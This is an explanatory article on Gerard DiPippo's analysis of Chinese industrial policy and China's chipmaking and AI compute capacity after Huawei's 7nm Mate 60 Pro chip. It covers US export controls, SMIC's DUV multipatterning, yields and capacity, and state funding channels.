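# Gerard DiPippo on China's chipmaking and AI computing capacity after Huawei's 7-nanometre chip

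## Who Gerard DiPippo is and what Huawei's chip was

The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro smartphone on August 29, 2023. Huawei's design subsidiary, HiSilicon, designed the phone's main processor, the Kirin 9000s. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced maker of logic chips, manufactured it on a 7-nanometre (7nm) process. The United States had spent several years trying to prevent such production, and the phone set off an argument about whether American restrictions on chip technology were holding China back. Gerard DiPippo, an economist of China who spent 11 years in US intelligence, has written and spoken about both the American restrictions and the Chinese state's drive to build industries that foreign suppliers cannot cut off.

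### The phone and its processor

Huawei brought the phone out quietly, and its contents were at first a matter of rumour. Dick James, in *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, recalled that the press suspected a chip from SMIC, on the reasoning that Huawei's best phone would need at least 7nm technology to perform as it should. James wrote for TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to learn how their makers built them. TechInsights got hold of a phone, opened it and confirmed that the processor came from SMIC's second-generation 7nm process. The evidence was physical. The die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, had features that pointed to SMIC, as Matthew Schleich and William Reinsch explained in CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip*. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a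 Washington think tank.)

"7nm" names a process node, or generation of chip manufacturing. A smaller number means denser and more efficient chips, though it no longer measures any part of them. SMIC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, which brought out its first 7nm chip in 2018. By the autumn of 2023, TSMC and Samsung were producing at 3nm and 4nm, and Fortune (2023) described the Huawei processor as "a few generations behind". Schleich and Reinsch put SMIC's lag at four to five years, counting from 2019, when TSMC was producing 7nm chips at full scale.

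The finding surprised officials in Washington because American export controls were supposed to have made such a chip impossible. Export controls are rules that require a government licence, often refused, to sell listed goods or technology to listed countries or companies. Since 2020 the US had used them to try to stop SMIC from making chips at 10nm or below, and the rules of October 2022 aimed to push Chinese chipmaking back further. Fortune (2024) later called the processor much more advanced than US officials had thought possible. It came to light around the time of a visit to China by Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary in charge of enforcing the rules.

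But Huawei had used 7nm chips before, and SMIC had some experience with them. In late 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7nm processors, and TSMC made the chips for both, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. In May 2019 Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, its register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive US technology. In 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made with American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei had sold 240 million phones in 2019, but early in 2023 it told investors that it hoped to sell 30 million that year. SMIC was selling 7nm chips for cryptocurrency mining machines by July 2022 at the latest, but those are simpler to make than a phone processor. The Mate 60 Pro was new because it put a complicated chip from a Chinese foundry in a product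 meant for millions of buyers. After the launch Huawei raised its 2023 projection to roughly 40 million phones, about half of them with the new processor.

Raimondo said on September 19 that there was "no evidence" that China could make 7nm chips at scale, then told a Senate hearing in early October that the reports were "incredibly disturbing". Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led a letter calling for a full blockade of Huawei and SMIC and criminal prosecutions of their executives. Chinese state media said that American suppression had failed. The longer of the two CSIS papers took the more defensible position that the chip was good evidence that the controls were not achieving everything their designers wanted, but gave little reason to think they were useless.

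Developers train AI models on AI accelerators rather than phone processors. Accelerators are chips built to train or run these models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend series. How much computing power, or compute, Chinese developers have for this work depends partly on how many accelerators Chinese foundries can make. The phone is relevant to AI because of the factory that made its chip. AI chips are usually made at 7nm or below, as Schleich and Reinsch pointed out for CSIS, so a foundry that can make a respectable 7nm phone processor has gone some way towards making accelerators too. A teardown of a single phone cannot show whether the foundry can make enough of them at a bearable cost.

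### DiPippo's career

DiPippo studied economics and philosophy at Dartmouth College. At the CIA he was a senior economic analyst who covered East Asia, South Asia and global economic issues, according to a speaker biography from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. From 2018 to 2021 he was deputy national intelligence officer for economic issues at the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, and he led those agencies' economic analysis of East Asia. He held that post while Washington built the first version of the controls, putting Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. Anything he wrote about the controls in that post is not public.

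He then joined CSIS as a senior fellow in its Economics Program. ChinaFile still listed him there in February 2023 and gave his subjects as China's economy, US-China economic relations, sanctions, currency questions and industrial policy, but not semiconductors. He next went to Bloomberg Economics as senior geoeconomics analyst. By February 2025 he was writing for RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, where he became an associate director of the China Research Center.

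He has since left RAND as well. Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, now lists him on its staff and describes his field as China's economy, US-China relations, industrial policy and economic statecraft. He seems to have moved between the end of October 2025, when he still referred to a RAND colleague on Bluesky, and June 2026, when the author note in a RAND report described his job there in the past tense.

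DiPippo appears to have made no public statement about the Mate 60 Pro or its processor, so his view of what the chip meant has to be inferred from his broader work on export controls, industrial policy and AI. Neither the teardown that Bloomberg News did with TechInsights nor the two CSIS papers cited above are his work, but readers could easily credit him with them by mistake because he has worked for both Bloomberg and CSIS.

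### The writings and talks

The earliest relevant item is a CSIS podcast episode from October 2022, *Controlling China's Access to Semiconductors*, which came out ten months before the Mate 60 Pro. In it, DiPippo and Emily Benson, a trade specialist at CSIS, discussed the broad chip rules that the US government had just issued. They expected the rules to affect large portions of China's technology industry, and they also talked about the cost to chip companies elsewhere that depend on China as an export market. This is the closest DiPippo came on record to a forecast before the phone's release, though he shared it with Benson, and "large portions" is too vague for one phone to confirm or refute.

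His next relevant piece is "Focus on the New Economy, Not the Old", a commentary he wrote alone and RAND published in February 2025. DiPippo argues that two common accounts of China are both true. One is of decline, with a collapsed property market, indebted local governments and gloomy consumers, and the other is of a country that leads the world in manufacturing and innovates fast. He explains that the "new economy" of high technology is growing quickly but is too small a share of the whole to make up for weakness in the old one. RAND said in a newsletter that the lesson for Western policymakers is to distinguish macro trends from micro ones. If that is right, slow GDP growth in China is a bad guide to what a favoured company like SMIC can do.

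DiPippo gave a talk on the same theme on April 30, 2025, in an Indo-Pacific speaker series for Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a US defence research programme. The written summary, NSI's *Focus on the New Economy, Not the Old* (2025), says he described China's new economy as dominant in some sectors, with artificial intelligence as the example. That wording is somewhat doubtful because it is the hosts' paraphrase, and the slides for the talk contain no measure of AI capability or compute.

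DiPippo first published on computing power in *Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a report of June 26, 2025, on the Chinese government's support for AI, from chips to applications. He is the fourth of its five authors, after Kyle Chan, Gregory Smith and Jimmy Goodrich and before Konstantin Pilz. The report's estimates of chips and computing power belong to the group, and the order of names gives no reason to credit them to him in particular.

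The most recent work is *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a report of more than 100 pages that RAND published on June 11, 2026. It examines how the Chinese state under Xi Jinping directs money, firms and local governments towards priority technologies. DiPippo is the first author, and his co-authors are Jonathon Sine, who studies state capacity and industrial policy, and Benjamin Lenain, who works on Chinese foreign policy and economics. They finished their main research in autumn 2025 and followed events through March 2026, with a few later updates.

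DiPippo (2025) also wrote short posts on Bluesky that year about tariffs, the rerouting of trade, China's fiscal deficit, youth unemployment and Taiwan. A few were more closely related to chips. In March he listed semiconductors among the US industries most exposed to the Chinese market, based on the foreign affiliates that American companies own. In October he wrote that Beijing had been copying the American economic-security toolkit and was building its own means to "preserve chokepoints, and respond in kind". Both remarks treat technology controls as something two governments do to each other through their companies, as an economist of sanctions would.

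### What an economist's evidence can show

The slides from DiPippo's April 2025 talk are fairly typical of DiPippo's work. Nearly every slide is a chart of official statistics from China's statistics bureau, the Chinese and American customs services or international bodies. In *Focus on the New, Not the Old*, DiPippo (2025) used them to show that China's GDP has stopped catching up with America's, while China's manufacturing sector is already larger. Another chart ranks industries by how fast fixed investment (spending on plant, buildings and equipment) grew between 2019 and 2024. Electrical machinery comes first, followed by computers and electronics, and property comes last. These data are useful for studying a chip industry because they show where money was invested across the whole economy over several years, and they don't depend on what Huawei or SMIC chooses to reveal.

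An event like the Mate 60 Pro hardly shows up in the same statistics. One of the slides compares China's share of world exports across a dozen or so high-technology goods in 2023. China's share in integrated circuits ranks just below its share in goods of all kinds and far below its share in solar panels or lithium-ion batteries. But the customs code behind that figure covers the value of all integrated circuits, without separating 7nm processors from cheap washing machine controllers. A processor that leaves China inside a phone counts as part of a smartphone, and one inside a phone sold in China does not count as an export at all.

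Economists who do sort chips by node run into a version of the same problem. The Federal Reserve (2025) divided the world's chipmaking capacity into three groups by country, using figures for the third quarter of 2023, the quarter in which Huawei released the phone:

| Process node | China's share of world capacity |
|---|---|
| 28nm and above ("legacy") | 30% |
| 6nm to 27nm ("advanced") | 18% |
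| 5nm and below ("cutting-edge") | 0% |

A foundry that moves from 14nm to 7nm stays in this table's middle group, so the advance that greatly disturbed Raimondo would not, by itself, have changed any of the figures.

Engineering evidence has to fill that gap. Trade and investment data do not reveal SMIC's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, or how well a Huawei accelerator performs beside one from Nvidia. They cannot even establish that a 7nm line exists, which TechInsights did by dismantling a phone in its laboratory. But TechInsights could not learn from a die who had paid for the production line, whether it made money, or how long the state would support it if it did not. DiPippo's training is most useful for these questions.

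Answering these questions takes more than trade statistics, so for the 2026 report DiPippo and colleagues also drew on Party directives and other Chinese-language policy documents, company accounts, data on individual sectors, an expert workshop and a survey of Chinese academic writing. Company accounts record the subsidies and tax breaks that listed firms receive, so they can reveal support that isn't visible in national totals. They are less useful when the state gives orders instead of money. If Beijing tells a bank to lend or a firm to buy Chinese equipment, the bank or buyer bears the cost, and it doesn't appear in the accounts of the company that benefits. The three authors concede that such costs are difficult to measure.

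## How SMIC made 7nm chips under export controls, and what the controls still limit

SMIC made the Mate 60 Pro's processor without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which leading foundries now use for such chips. Lithography machines print a chip's circuits onto a wafer with light, and EUV machines, the newest kind, print the finest patterns. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes them, and under American pressure the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. SMIC instead used older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and put each wafer through them many times. This method is slow and causes more defects, which is a bigger problem for AI accelerators than for phones.

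### What the rules restricted

The US Commerce Department announced its broad chip export controls on October 7, 2022. Three weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States would no longer settle for keeping China a few generations behind and now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". The United States was also trying for the first time to set back the chipmaking China already had, as Matthew Reynolds pointed out in CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*.

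The rules cut Chinese buyers off from the most advanced chips for AI and supercomputers, and Chinese designers from American software for designing advanced chips. They barred exports to China of a narrow set of deposition machines, which lay thin films on a wafer. Restrictions on other American chipmaking equipment depended on its use, so a supplier could not knowingly ship it to a Chinese plant that made logic chips at 16nm or below. US persons also needed a licence to help such a plant, even through a foreign firm.

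A test based on use is hard to enforce because most machines that can make 28nm chips can also make 7nm ones. Gregory Allen, who wrote the longer of the two CSIS papers on the phone, described how this had already undermined the controls on SMIC. Under the company's 2020 listing, officials were to presume refusal only for items "uniquely required" for chips at 10nm or below, which covered hardly anything except EUV machines. They judged other applications case by case, and between November 2020 and April 2021 they approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers. The 2022 rules did not depend on that phrase, but suppliers still relied on what SMIC told them about where a machine was going.

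The allies' controls on chipmaking tools took effect later, Japan's in July 2023 and the Netherlands' in September. Dutch firms had until the end of the year to deliver orders that already had licences. China stocked up in the meantime. Allen cited a Financial Times analysis of customs data showing that Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023.

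Washington tightened the rules twice more under President Biden, as Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher describe in CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. In 2023 the US claimed authority over advanced foreign lithography machines with any American content. In 2024 it extended that authority to other tools made abroad with American technology, added controls on tools for multiple exposure, and put 140 more companies on the Entity List, including several with suspected ties to Huawei. Suppliers now also have to check whether an older plant is connected to an advanced one. An overhead track had carried wafers between two such SMIC plants, so a machine sold legally to the older plant could work on advanced chips.

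DiPippo and Emily Benson recorded their podcast soon after the first of these rules came out. According to CSIS's written summary, they called American semiconductors an essential tool of US economic policy towards China and discussed political as well as economic effects in China. The summary doesn't mention SMIC or any process node. They also discussed the cost to foreign chip firms, which a paper by Reynolds from the same CSIS programme helps explain. Reynolds noted that China was the largest market for the three big American toolmakers, and that they paid for new research partly with profits from selling older equipment. Reynolds argued that lost sales in China could therefore slow American innovation too, but the summary does not show whether DiPippo shared this view.

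### How DUV machines print 7nm features

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and etching then cuts the pattern into the wafer. The light limits how close together the lines can be. In one exposure, DUV machines can print lines as close as roughly 80 nanometres apart, measured from centre to centre. The finest wiring in SMIC's process for the Mate 60 Pro chip has lines about 40 nanometres apart.

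A foundry can get round the limit by splitting a dense pattern between two masks. It prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer again, then uses the second mask to add the lines in between. Harithas and Schumacher compare this to building a detailed picture from several simpler stencils.

Another method needs fewer exposures but more processing. The foundry prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls of film for each line. Doing this twice gives four walls per line. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, found signs of this method when it took apart a newer Huawei phone chip. SMIC seems to have printed lines 128 nanometres apart and quadrupled them to get transistor fins 32 nanometres apart, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). Extra exposures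 then cut the lines to the right lengths.

Each added step must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, and each risks damaging the wafer. The extra exposures also take machine time. In SemiAnalysis's *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) assumed that a DUV machine could do about 165 exposures an hour and that a 7nm wafer needed 60, so one machine would finish fewer than three wafers an hour. Fifteen machines, the number they had heard SMIC would install in its first 7nm plant, could then make about 30,000 wafers a month if they ran without a break. SMIC can raise that figure only by buying more machines, running them faster or using fewer exposures per wafer.

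Patel and colleagues estimated that making 5nm chips without EUV would raise the cost of lithography by 55% to 60%. Since lithography is about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, the whole wafer would cost about 20% more. A subsidised company could absorb that increase, but the estimate excludes the cost of chips that fail.

### Why a phone chip is easier to make than an AI chip

Defects lower the yield of large chips more than that of small ones. If defects fall on a wafer at random, the yield is Y = exp(−A × D), where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. If D were 0.2, for example, a phone chip of 1.1 square centimetres would have a yield of about 80%. An AI chip of 6.6 square centimetres, six times as large, would have a yield of about 27%, which is the chance that six phone chips would all be free of defects.

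These sizes are realistic. Allen estimated that about 550 of Huawei's phone chips fit on a wafer, or a little over 1.1 square centimetres each after allowing for waste at the edge. The phone chip that SemiAnalysis took apart in 2026 measured about 1.4 square centimetres. For AI chips, Patel and colleagues calculated that 30,000 wafers a month could supply more than 10 million Nvidia H100s a year at a 50% yield, which implies only 55 or 60 per wafer.

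Nobody outside SMIC knew its yield in 2023, and published estimates varied widely. Schleich and Reinsch wrote for CSIS that it could be as low as 15%. Allen's industry sources put it at about 50%, compared with the 76% that TSMC, also working without EUV, had reached on its early 7nm chips in 2017. SemiAnalysis had heard of a defect density of about 0.14, which would mean a much better yield than either CSIS estimate. The table applies the formula to each estimate, treating the two CSIS figures as yields for the phone chip.

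| Source of the estimate | Defects per cm² | Yield, phone chip (1.1 cm²) | Yield, AI chip (6.6 cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 0.14 | 86% | 40% |
| Illustration | 0.20 | 80% | 27% |
| Allen's industry sources | 0.63 | 50% | under 2% |
| Schleich and Reinsch, low case | 1.72 | 15% | almost none |

At a 50% yield, Huawei's phone chip is expensive, but the company can still sell phones. A large AI chip would be close to impossible to make at the same defect rate. The difference between the two can be huge, though ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, was right about the engineering when it argued that a frontier AI chip differed from Huawei's phone chip "in degree, not in kind".

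Real AI chips have somewhat better yields than the formula suggests. They contain many copies of the same small processor, so a designer can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. A company can also split a large design into smaller dies and join the good ones in a single package. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers this a route to reasonable yields for Chinese firms. In the illustration, splitting the AI chip into two dies of 3.3 square centimetres each raises the yield per die from 27% to 52%. Defects also become rarer as a foundry gains experience. Allen noted that AI chip companies usually move to a new process about two years after phone makers, when the defect rate has come down.

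### The dispute over the phone in 2023

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis took the phone as proof that the controls were failing. They argued that SMIC's process was a true 7nm one with good yields, and that SMIC was buying tools supposedly for 28nm production and using them for 7nm. Allen's sources disagreed about whether anyone was diverting complete machines in this way, and he found no proof on either side. SemiAnalysis also forecast that, unless the rules changed, Huawei and SMIC would have a true 5nm chip in 2025 or 2026, and Chinese firms would be making chips as good as Nvidia's A100 in significant volumes within two years.

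Allen argued that the gap between China and the leading foundries had shrunk despite the controls, and that SMIC's best technology had advanced even though the rules were meant to set it back. But he thought the phone was better evidence about the older, looser rules than about the new rules of October 2022, because SMIC had been working on the process since early 2020 at the latest and had bought much of its equipment before the new rules.

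Raimondo initially said the US had no evidence of production at scale. The following spring, Hawkins and Diaz (2024) reported in *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'* that she said Huawei's latest phone showed China still lagged in advanced chips. The second claim has held up better. Huawei planned to put the chip in about 20 million phones in 2023, which would take only about 6,000 wafers a month at 550 chips a wafer and a 50% yield. Allen's sources thought SMIC already had nearly twice that capacity at 7nm. Huawei later released several more phone chips made by SMIC, so production at the scale phones need was clearly possible.

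DiPippo's stated views do not put him on any of these sides. The forecast he shared with Benson was about China's technology industry broadly. Export controls can hurt many firms that need foreign chips and tools even while one well-supplied foundry keeps improving.

### SMIC's process and capacity by late 2026

Huawei's next flagship phone, the Mate 70, was the first good test of whether the controls still limited SMIC. Reports had suggested that Huawei would move to 5nm in 2024, but TechInsights found that the phone's processor used the same 7nm process as the Mate 60 Pro's. *Huawei's new Mate 70 phone shows its chip advances are stalling* (Savov and Wu, 2024) reported that the die was 15% larger and that SMIC was struggling with poor yield and reliability. This was evidence that the controls had some effect, though it is not unusual for a foundry to go a year without a new process.

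SMIC kept making its chips denser in 2025, but more slowly than SemiAnalysis had expected. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a new process, N+3, in the Kirin 9030 chip of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. TechInsights classed it as an improved 7nm process, well short of the 5nm that TSMC and Samsung sell. In 2023, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had forecast that N+3 would be a "5nm" process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre. In SemiAnalysis's later teardown, Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 million, about 13% below that and slightly above TSMC's N6, an improved version of its 7nm process. Schleich and Reinsch, by contrast, had underestimated SMIC when they wrote that the lack of EUV put a "hard stop" on anything smaller than 7nm.

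The new chip also performs worse than its density suggests. Ahmad and Wagner found that the low-power core in Apple's processors does 20% more work on integer calculations than the Kirin's fastest core, while using 1 watt compared with the Kirin core's 4.5. They attribute the gap to both Huawei's designs and SMIC's process. They think SMIC could reach roughly the density of TSMC's 5nm with one more generation of DUV, but expect this to take longer and cost more than the last step did.

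Capacity has fallen further short of the 2023 forecasts. SemiAnalysis had thought SMIC could easily reach 30,000 wafers a month at 7nm, and Allen's sources expected 50,000 by the end of 2024, though their figure included 14nm chips. In February 2026 China as a whole was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips, according to a Nikkei report cited in Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). Tom's Hardware treated the figures as monthly. The Nikkei report also gave a target of 100,000 within one to two years, and TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) added that some sources mentioned another 500,000 by 2030. These targets come from unnamed sources, and a fivefold increase in two years would be very fast for a foundry with restricted access to tools.

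SMIC's published results contain little information about its 7nm lines. AnySilicon puts the company's total capacity across all process nodes at about 1.1 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. Converted to the same measure, 20,000 12-inch wafers a month would be about 4% of that total. Third-quarter revenue reached a record $3.19 billion. In *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, a report in China's state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) credited AI-related demand. The products Ma named were power-management-type "BCD" chips, specialty memory and controllers, none of which is an accelerator.

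Customers' behaviour is better evidence of a shortage. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, called SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them. The next month, SMIC was raising prices with 93.7% of its total capacity in use, and Luke James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, described it as China's only foundry in the 7nm class. Its rival Hua Hong may soon become the second. Ahmad and Wagner reported that SMIC is licensing its 7nm processes to Hua Hong on government orders, but heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* put Hua Hong's likely output at only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

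A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is likely to send SMIC more orders, because part of it restricts foreign foundries that make chips for Chinese designers. Until then, a foundry such as TSMC could accept a commercial chip at 16nm or below without a separate licence if someone verified that it had no more than 30 billion transistors. *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Economic Observer* (经济观察报), explains that designers based in China have lost this route. Unless US officials have ruled that a chip is not controlled, its designer must wait for a licence or find a production line in mainland China. The newspaper also reported a market rumour, which TSMC had not confirmed, that the company had suspended the affected orders. The affected chips go into phones, cars and optical networks, so their designers may compete with makers of AI accelerators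 for space on SMIC's most advanced lines.

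## How Beijing pays for and directs chip self-sufficiency

Making 7nm chips without EUV costs more per wafer and wastes more wafers, so SMIC's progress depends partly on who pays the extra cost and for how long. DiPippo's work focuses on this question. In early 2025 he argued that China could keep building advanced industries while its economy slowed. In June 2026 he, Jonathon Sine and Benjamin Lenain described how the state pays for those industries, and some of their findings complicate his earlier argument.

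### Slow growth and fast-growing industries

RAND's *China's Economy* (2025), a newsletter that summarised DiPippo's 2025 commentary, quoted his warning against "conflating an economically slowing China with an industrially and technologically weaker China". High-tech industry is small compared with the rest of China's economy, but he expected it to keep creating strategic problems for the United States.

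In slides for an April 2025 talk, DiPippo showed that high-tech manufacturing grew faster than the wider economy between 2018 and 2024, after adjusting for inflation. He also charted the "new economy", the Chinese statistics bureau's category for new industries, businesses and business models. It contributed less to growth than the old economy did, though the 2024 figure is extrapolated from the previous three years.

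Heavy investment in solar panels and batteries led China to dominate world markets, but investment has not had the same result in chips. Investment in electronics has grown quickly, but China's share of world chip exports was still relatively low in the same slides, and DiPippo and colleagues show that the country was still a net importer of chips in 2025.

Gregory Allen endorsed DiPippo's argument in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. In the passage Allen quoted, DiPippo predicted that China's central and local governments would keep supporting high technology even if growth stayed weak. He wrote that Western policymakers "shouldn't make the mistake of believing China is down and out" and thought nobody should be surprised if China kept catching up or made breakthroughs in critical technologies, but he gave no target or date for chips. Allen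 also cited a much bolder claim by Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about advanced chips. Ren, who had obvious reasons to sound confident in front of Xi, said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that would make China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028.

The slow and fast parts of China's economy are hard to separate, as DiPippo's slides indicate. The property collapse that dragged down GDP also cut local governments' revenue from land sales, which had helped pay for industrial support. China's debt is mostly owed within the country, according to NSI's summary of the talk, so foreign lenders have little power to force spending cuts, but cities that earn less from land still have less money to give chip companies.

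### The five channels

DiPippo and colleagues sort China's industrial policy, meaning state action to build up chosen industries, into five channels with 18 instruments between them:

| Channel | Instruments |
|---|---|
| Fiscal | Subsidies, tax breaks, research support, procurement, talent programmes |
| Financial | State equity, directed credit, capital markets |
| Real economy | Cheap land and energy, industrial parks, trade and foreign-investment rules |
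| Party-firm | State-owned companies, Party presence and regulation, cultivation of private firms |
| Overseas | Belt and Road projects, lending, industrial parks abroad, technical standards |

A chip company can benefit from several of these at once. It might build on discounted land with money from a state fund and a state bank, pay a reduced tax rate, and sell to customers ordered to buy Chinese. Combining support this way can help an industry grow quickly but also create conflicting incentives. No single agency runs the system. Party bodies set priorities, and ministries and local governments carry them out with weaker coordination. The five-year plan published in March 2026 listed integrated circuits among the technologies that call for "extraordinary measures".

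In a 2022 CSIS report, DiPippo, Ilaria Mazzocco and Scott Kennedy estimated that China spent at least 1.7% of GDP on industrial policy in 2019, compared with 0.67% in South Korea and 0.39% in the United States. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) later estimated about 4% for 2023. The IMF's figure is higher mainly because it put a market value on cheap credit and land, and assumed that unlisted companies received support at the same rate as listed ones. Neither estimate includes procurement preferences or requirements to use local suppliers.

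### The national chip fund and its local counterparts

Beijing's best-known tool for funding the chip industry is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund". It is a guidance fund, in which the government provides the initial money and sets priorities while professional managers pick the investments, often alongside private investors. The state receives shares in return, so it can get its money back if a company does well.

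The Big Fund raised ¥139 billion in its first phase in 2014 and ¥200 billion in its second in 2019. The third, in 2024, was worth ¥344 billion (nearly $50 billion) and targeted chipmaking equipment and chip design. It was larger than the first two combined even though local budgets had tightened, which suggests that Beijing protected chip funding. The first phase reported a return of 125% between 2014 and 2019, but this was a gain on shares in listed companies and is weak evidence of how well their factories worked.

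In 2022 investigators accused senior managers at the fund of steering billions to favoured firms and embezzling state money. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor received large injections of local equity despite being unqualified, then collapsed. DiPippo and colleagues blame political pressure and weak oversight for such cases.

Guidance funds in China had spread well beyond chips by then. Their number grew from fewer than 100 in 2014 to more than 2,100 a decade later. By 2025 they had total commitments of more than ¥13 trillion but had invested only about half of that. Many local funds must invest within their own jurisdiction, so a city may back a weak local chip company over a better one elsewhere. Several cities may also end up paying for the same kind of plant.

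Even honest fund managers often avoided the risks that the funds were set up to take. More than half of local funds used contracts that required a start-up to buy back its shares if it missed a revenue or stock-listing target, which made the investment close to a loan. A typical fund also lasted six or seven years, while many companies working on difficult hardware need 12 to 15. A toolmaker might have to return the money before a foundry had finished testing its machine.

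Beijing has tried to reform its investment funds. Guidelines issued in January 2025 told officials to tolerate normal investment losses and not to judge a fund by a single project or year. Rules from January 2026 added national planning, lists of permitted and forbidden investments, and annual evaluations that can lead to warnings or reduced fees. Tolerating losses and tightening oversight conflict to some extent, since a manager who expects to be evaluated has good reason to avoid a risky chip start-up. DiPippo and colleagues doubt that tighter oversight alone can solve problems built into the funds' design, but think it is too early to judge the reforms.

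### Credit, tax breaks and cheap land

Chinese companies raise much more money from bank loans than from shares or bonds. The central bank influences who gets these loans by lending cheaply to banks that then lend to approved kinds of borrower. In 2024 it set up a ¥500 billion programme of this kind for technology and equipment upgrades. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, values cheap loans by the interest they save. For example, a company that borrows ¥10 billion at 2% when a similar borrower would pay 5% saves ¥300 million a year. By this measure, cheap borrowing was worth more than 2% of Chinese firms' revenue in 2023, a higher ratio than in any other region surveyed.

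DiPippo and colleagues think credit works best for expanding capacity and modernising equipment, and poorly for long, uncertain research. If so, credit is better suited to adding another DUV production line than to inventing a Chinese EUV machine.

Tax breaks do more for research. Chip and software companies get tax holidays lasting several years, and since 2023 any qualifying company can deduct twice what it spends on research from its taxable income. At the standard 25% tax rate, ¥100 million of research cuts the tax bill by ¥50 million instead of ¥25 million. The OECD estimated the implied subsidy at more than 32% of research spending in 2023, compared with an average of 15% among its members and 3% in the United States. These breaks are worth most to companies that make a profit, so a young toolmaker may gain less than an established chip designer.

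Help with land and power is less visible. The IMF found that manufacturers paid roughly two-thirds less for land than other buyers paid for nearby plots. Some provinces have cut electricity costs for data centres that use Chinese AI chips.

### Procurement and private firms

Beijing also uses government purchasing to create demand for domestic technology. Chinese government agencies must buy computers, servers and software that meet "secure and controllable" standards, which steers them away from foreign products. State Council rules issued in September 2025 also give domestic goods a 20% price advantage in government tenders. If evaluators mark a domestic bid down by that amount, a Chinese server offered at ¥120,000 counts as ¥96,000 and beats a foreign one at ¥100,000, although the agency still pays ¥120,000.

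Another policy pushes state-owned companies to try newly developed Chinese equipment. The manufacturer buys insurance against faults and the central government pays most of the premium, but the customer still bears part of the risk. DiPippo and colleagues do not say how many chipmaking tools have been sold this way. The possible market is very large, since state-owned companies bought about ¥38 trillion of goods and services in 2022, more than ten times as much as the government did.

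Private companies such as Huawei are harder to direct because the state does not own them. According to DiPippo and colleagues, state-backed organisations tend to build the expensive chip plants, while private firms lead in many other parts of the industry. They list Huawei's HiSilicon among the major private chip firms. They warn that state-owned companies' advantages in credit and procurement can crowd out private firms.

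The state has several ways to steer private firms. A Chinese survey found that half of private firms had a Party organisation by 2018. State bodies have taken stakes of 1% to 2%, with special voting rights, in internet companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. By late 2024 the government had also named about 14,600 promising smaller manufacturers "Little Giants", which gives them easier credit, tax incentives and priority in procurement. Under another scheme, local officials work with a leading company that organises the suppliers in its industry. Ren's account of 2,000 companies working under his leadership sounds similar, but DiPippo and his co-authors mention Huawei only in passing and do not make the comparison.

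### From subsidies to mandates

Direct support has fallen since about 2022. For the first two rows of the table, DiPippo and colleagues added up figures from the accounts of 5,377 listed non-financial companies. They calculated tax breaks as the difference between the tax a company paid and what it would have owed at a 25% rate.

| Type of support | Peak | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cash subsidies to listed companies | ¥240 billion (2022) | ¥182 billion (2025) |
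| Tax breaks to listed companies | ¥367 billion (2022) | ¥308 billion (2025) |
| Government procurement, share of GDP | 4.1% (2016) | 2.5% (2024) |

Subsidies have fallen mainly because the government is short of money. After Beijing restricted borrowing by property developers in 2020, land sales collapsed and local governments lost much of their income. By 2025 the combined government deficit had reached 9% of GDP. Industrial and information technology companies took the largest subsidy cuts in 2024, although semiconductor firms still ranked near the top for subsidies relative to profits over 2021–2025. Tax breaks have also fallen, but partly because profits did, so the decline does not necessarily mean that the state has become less generous.

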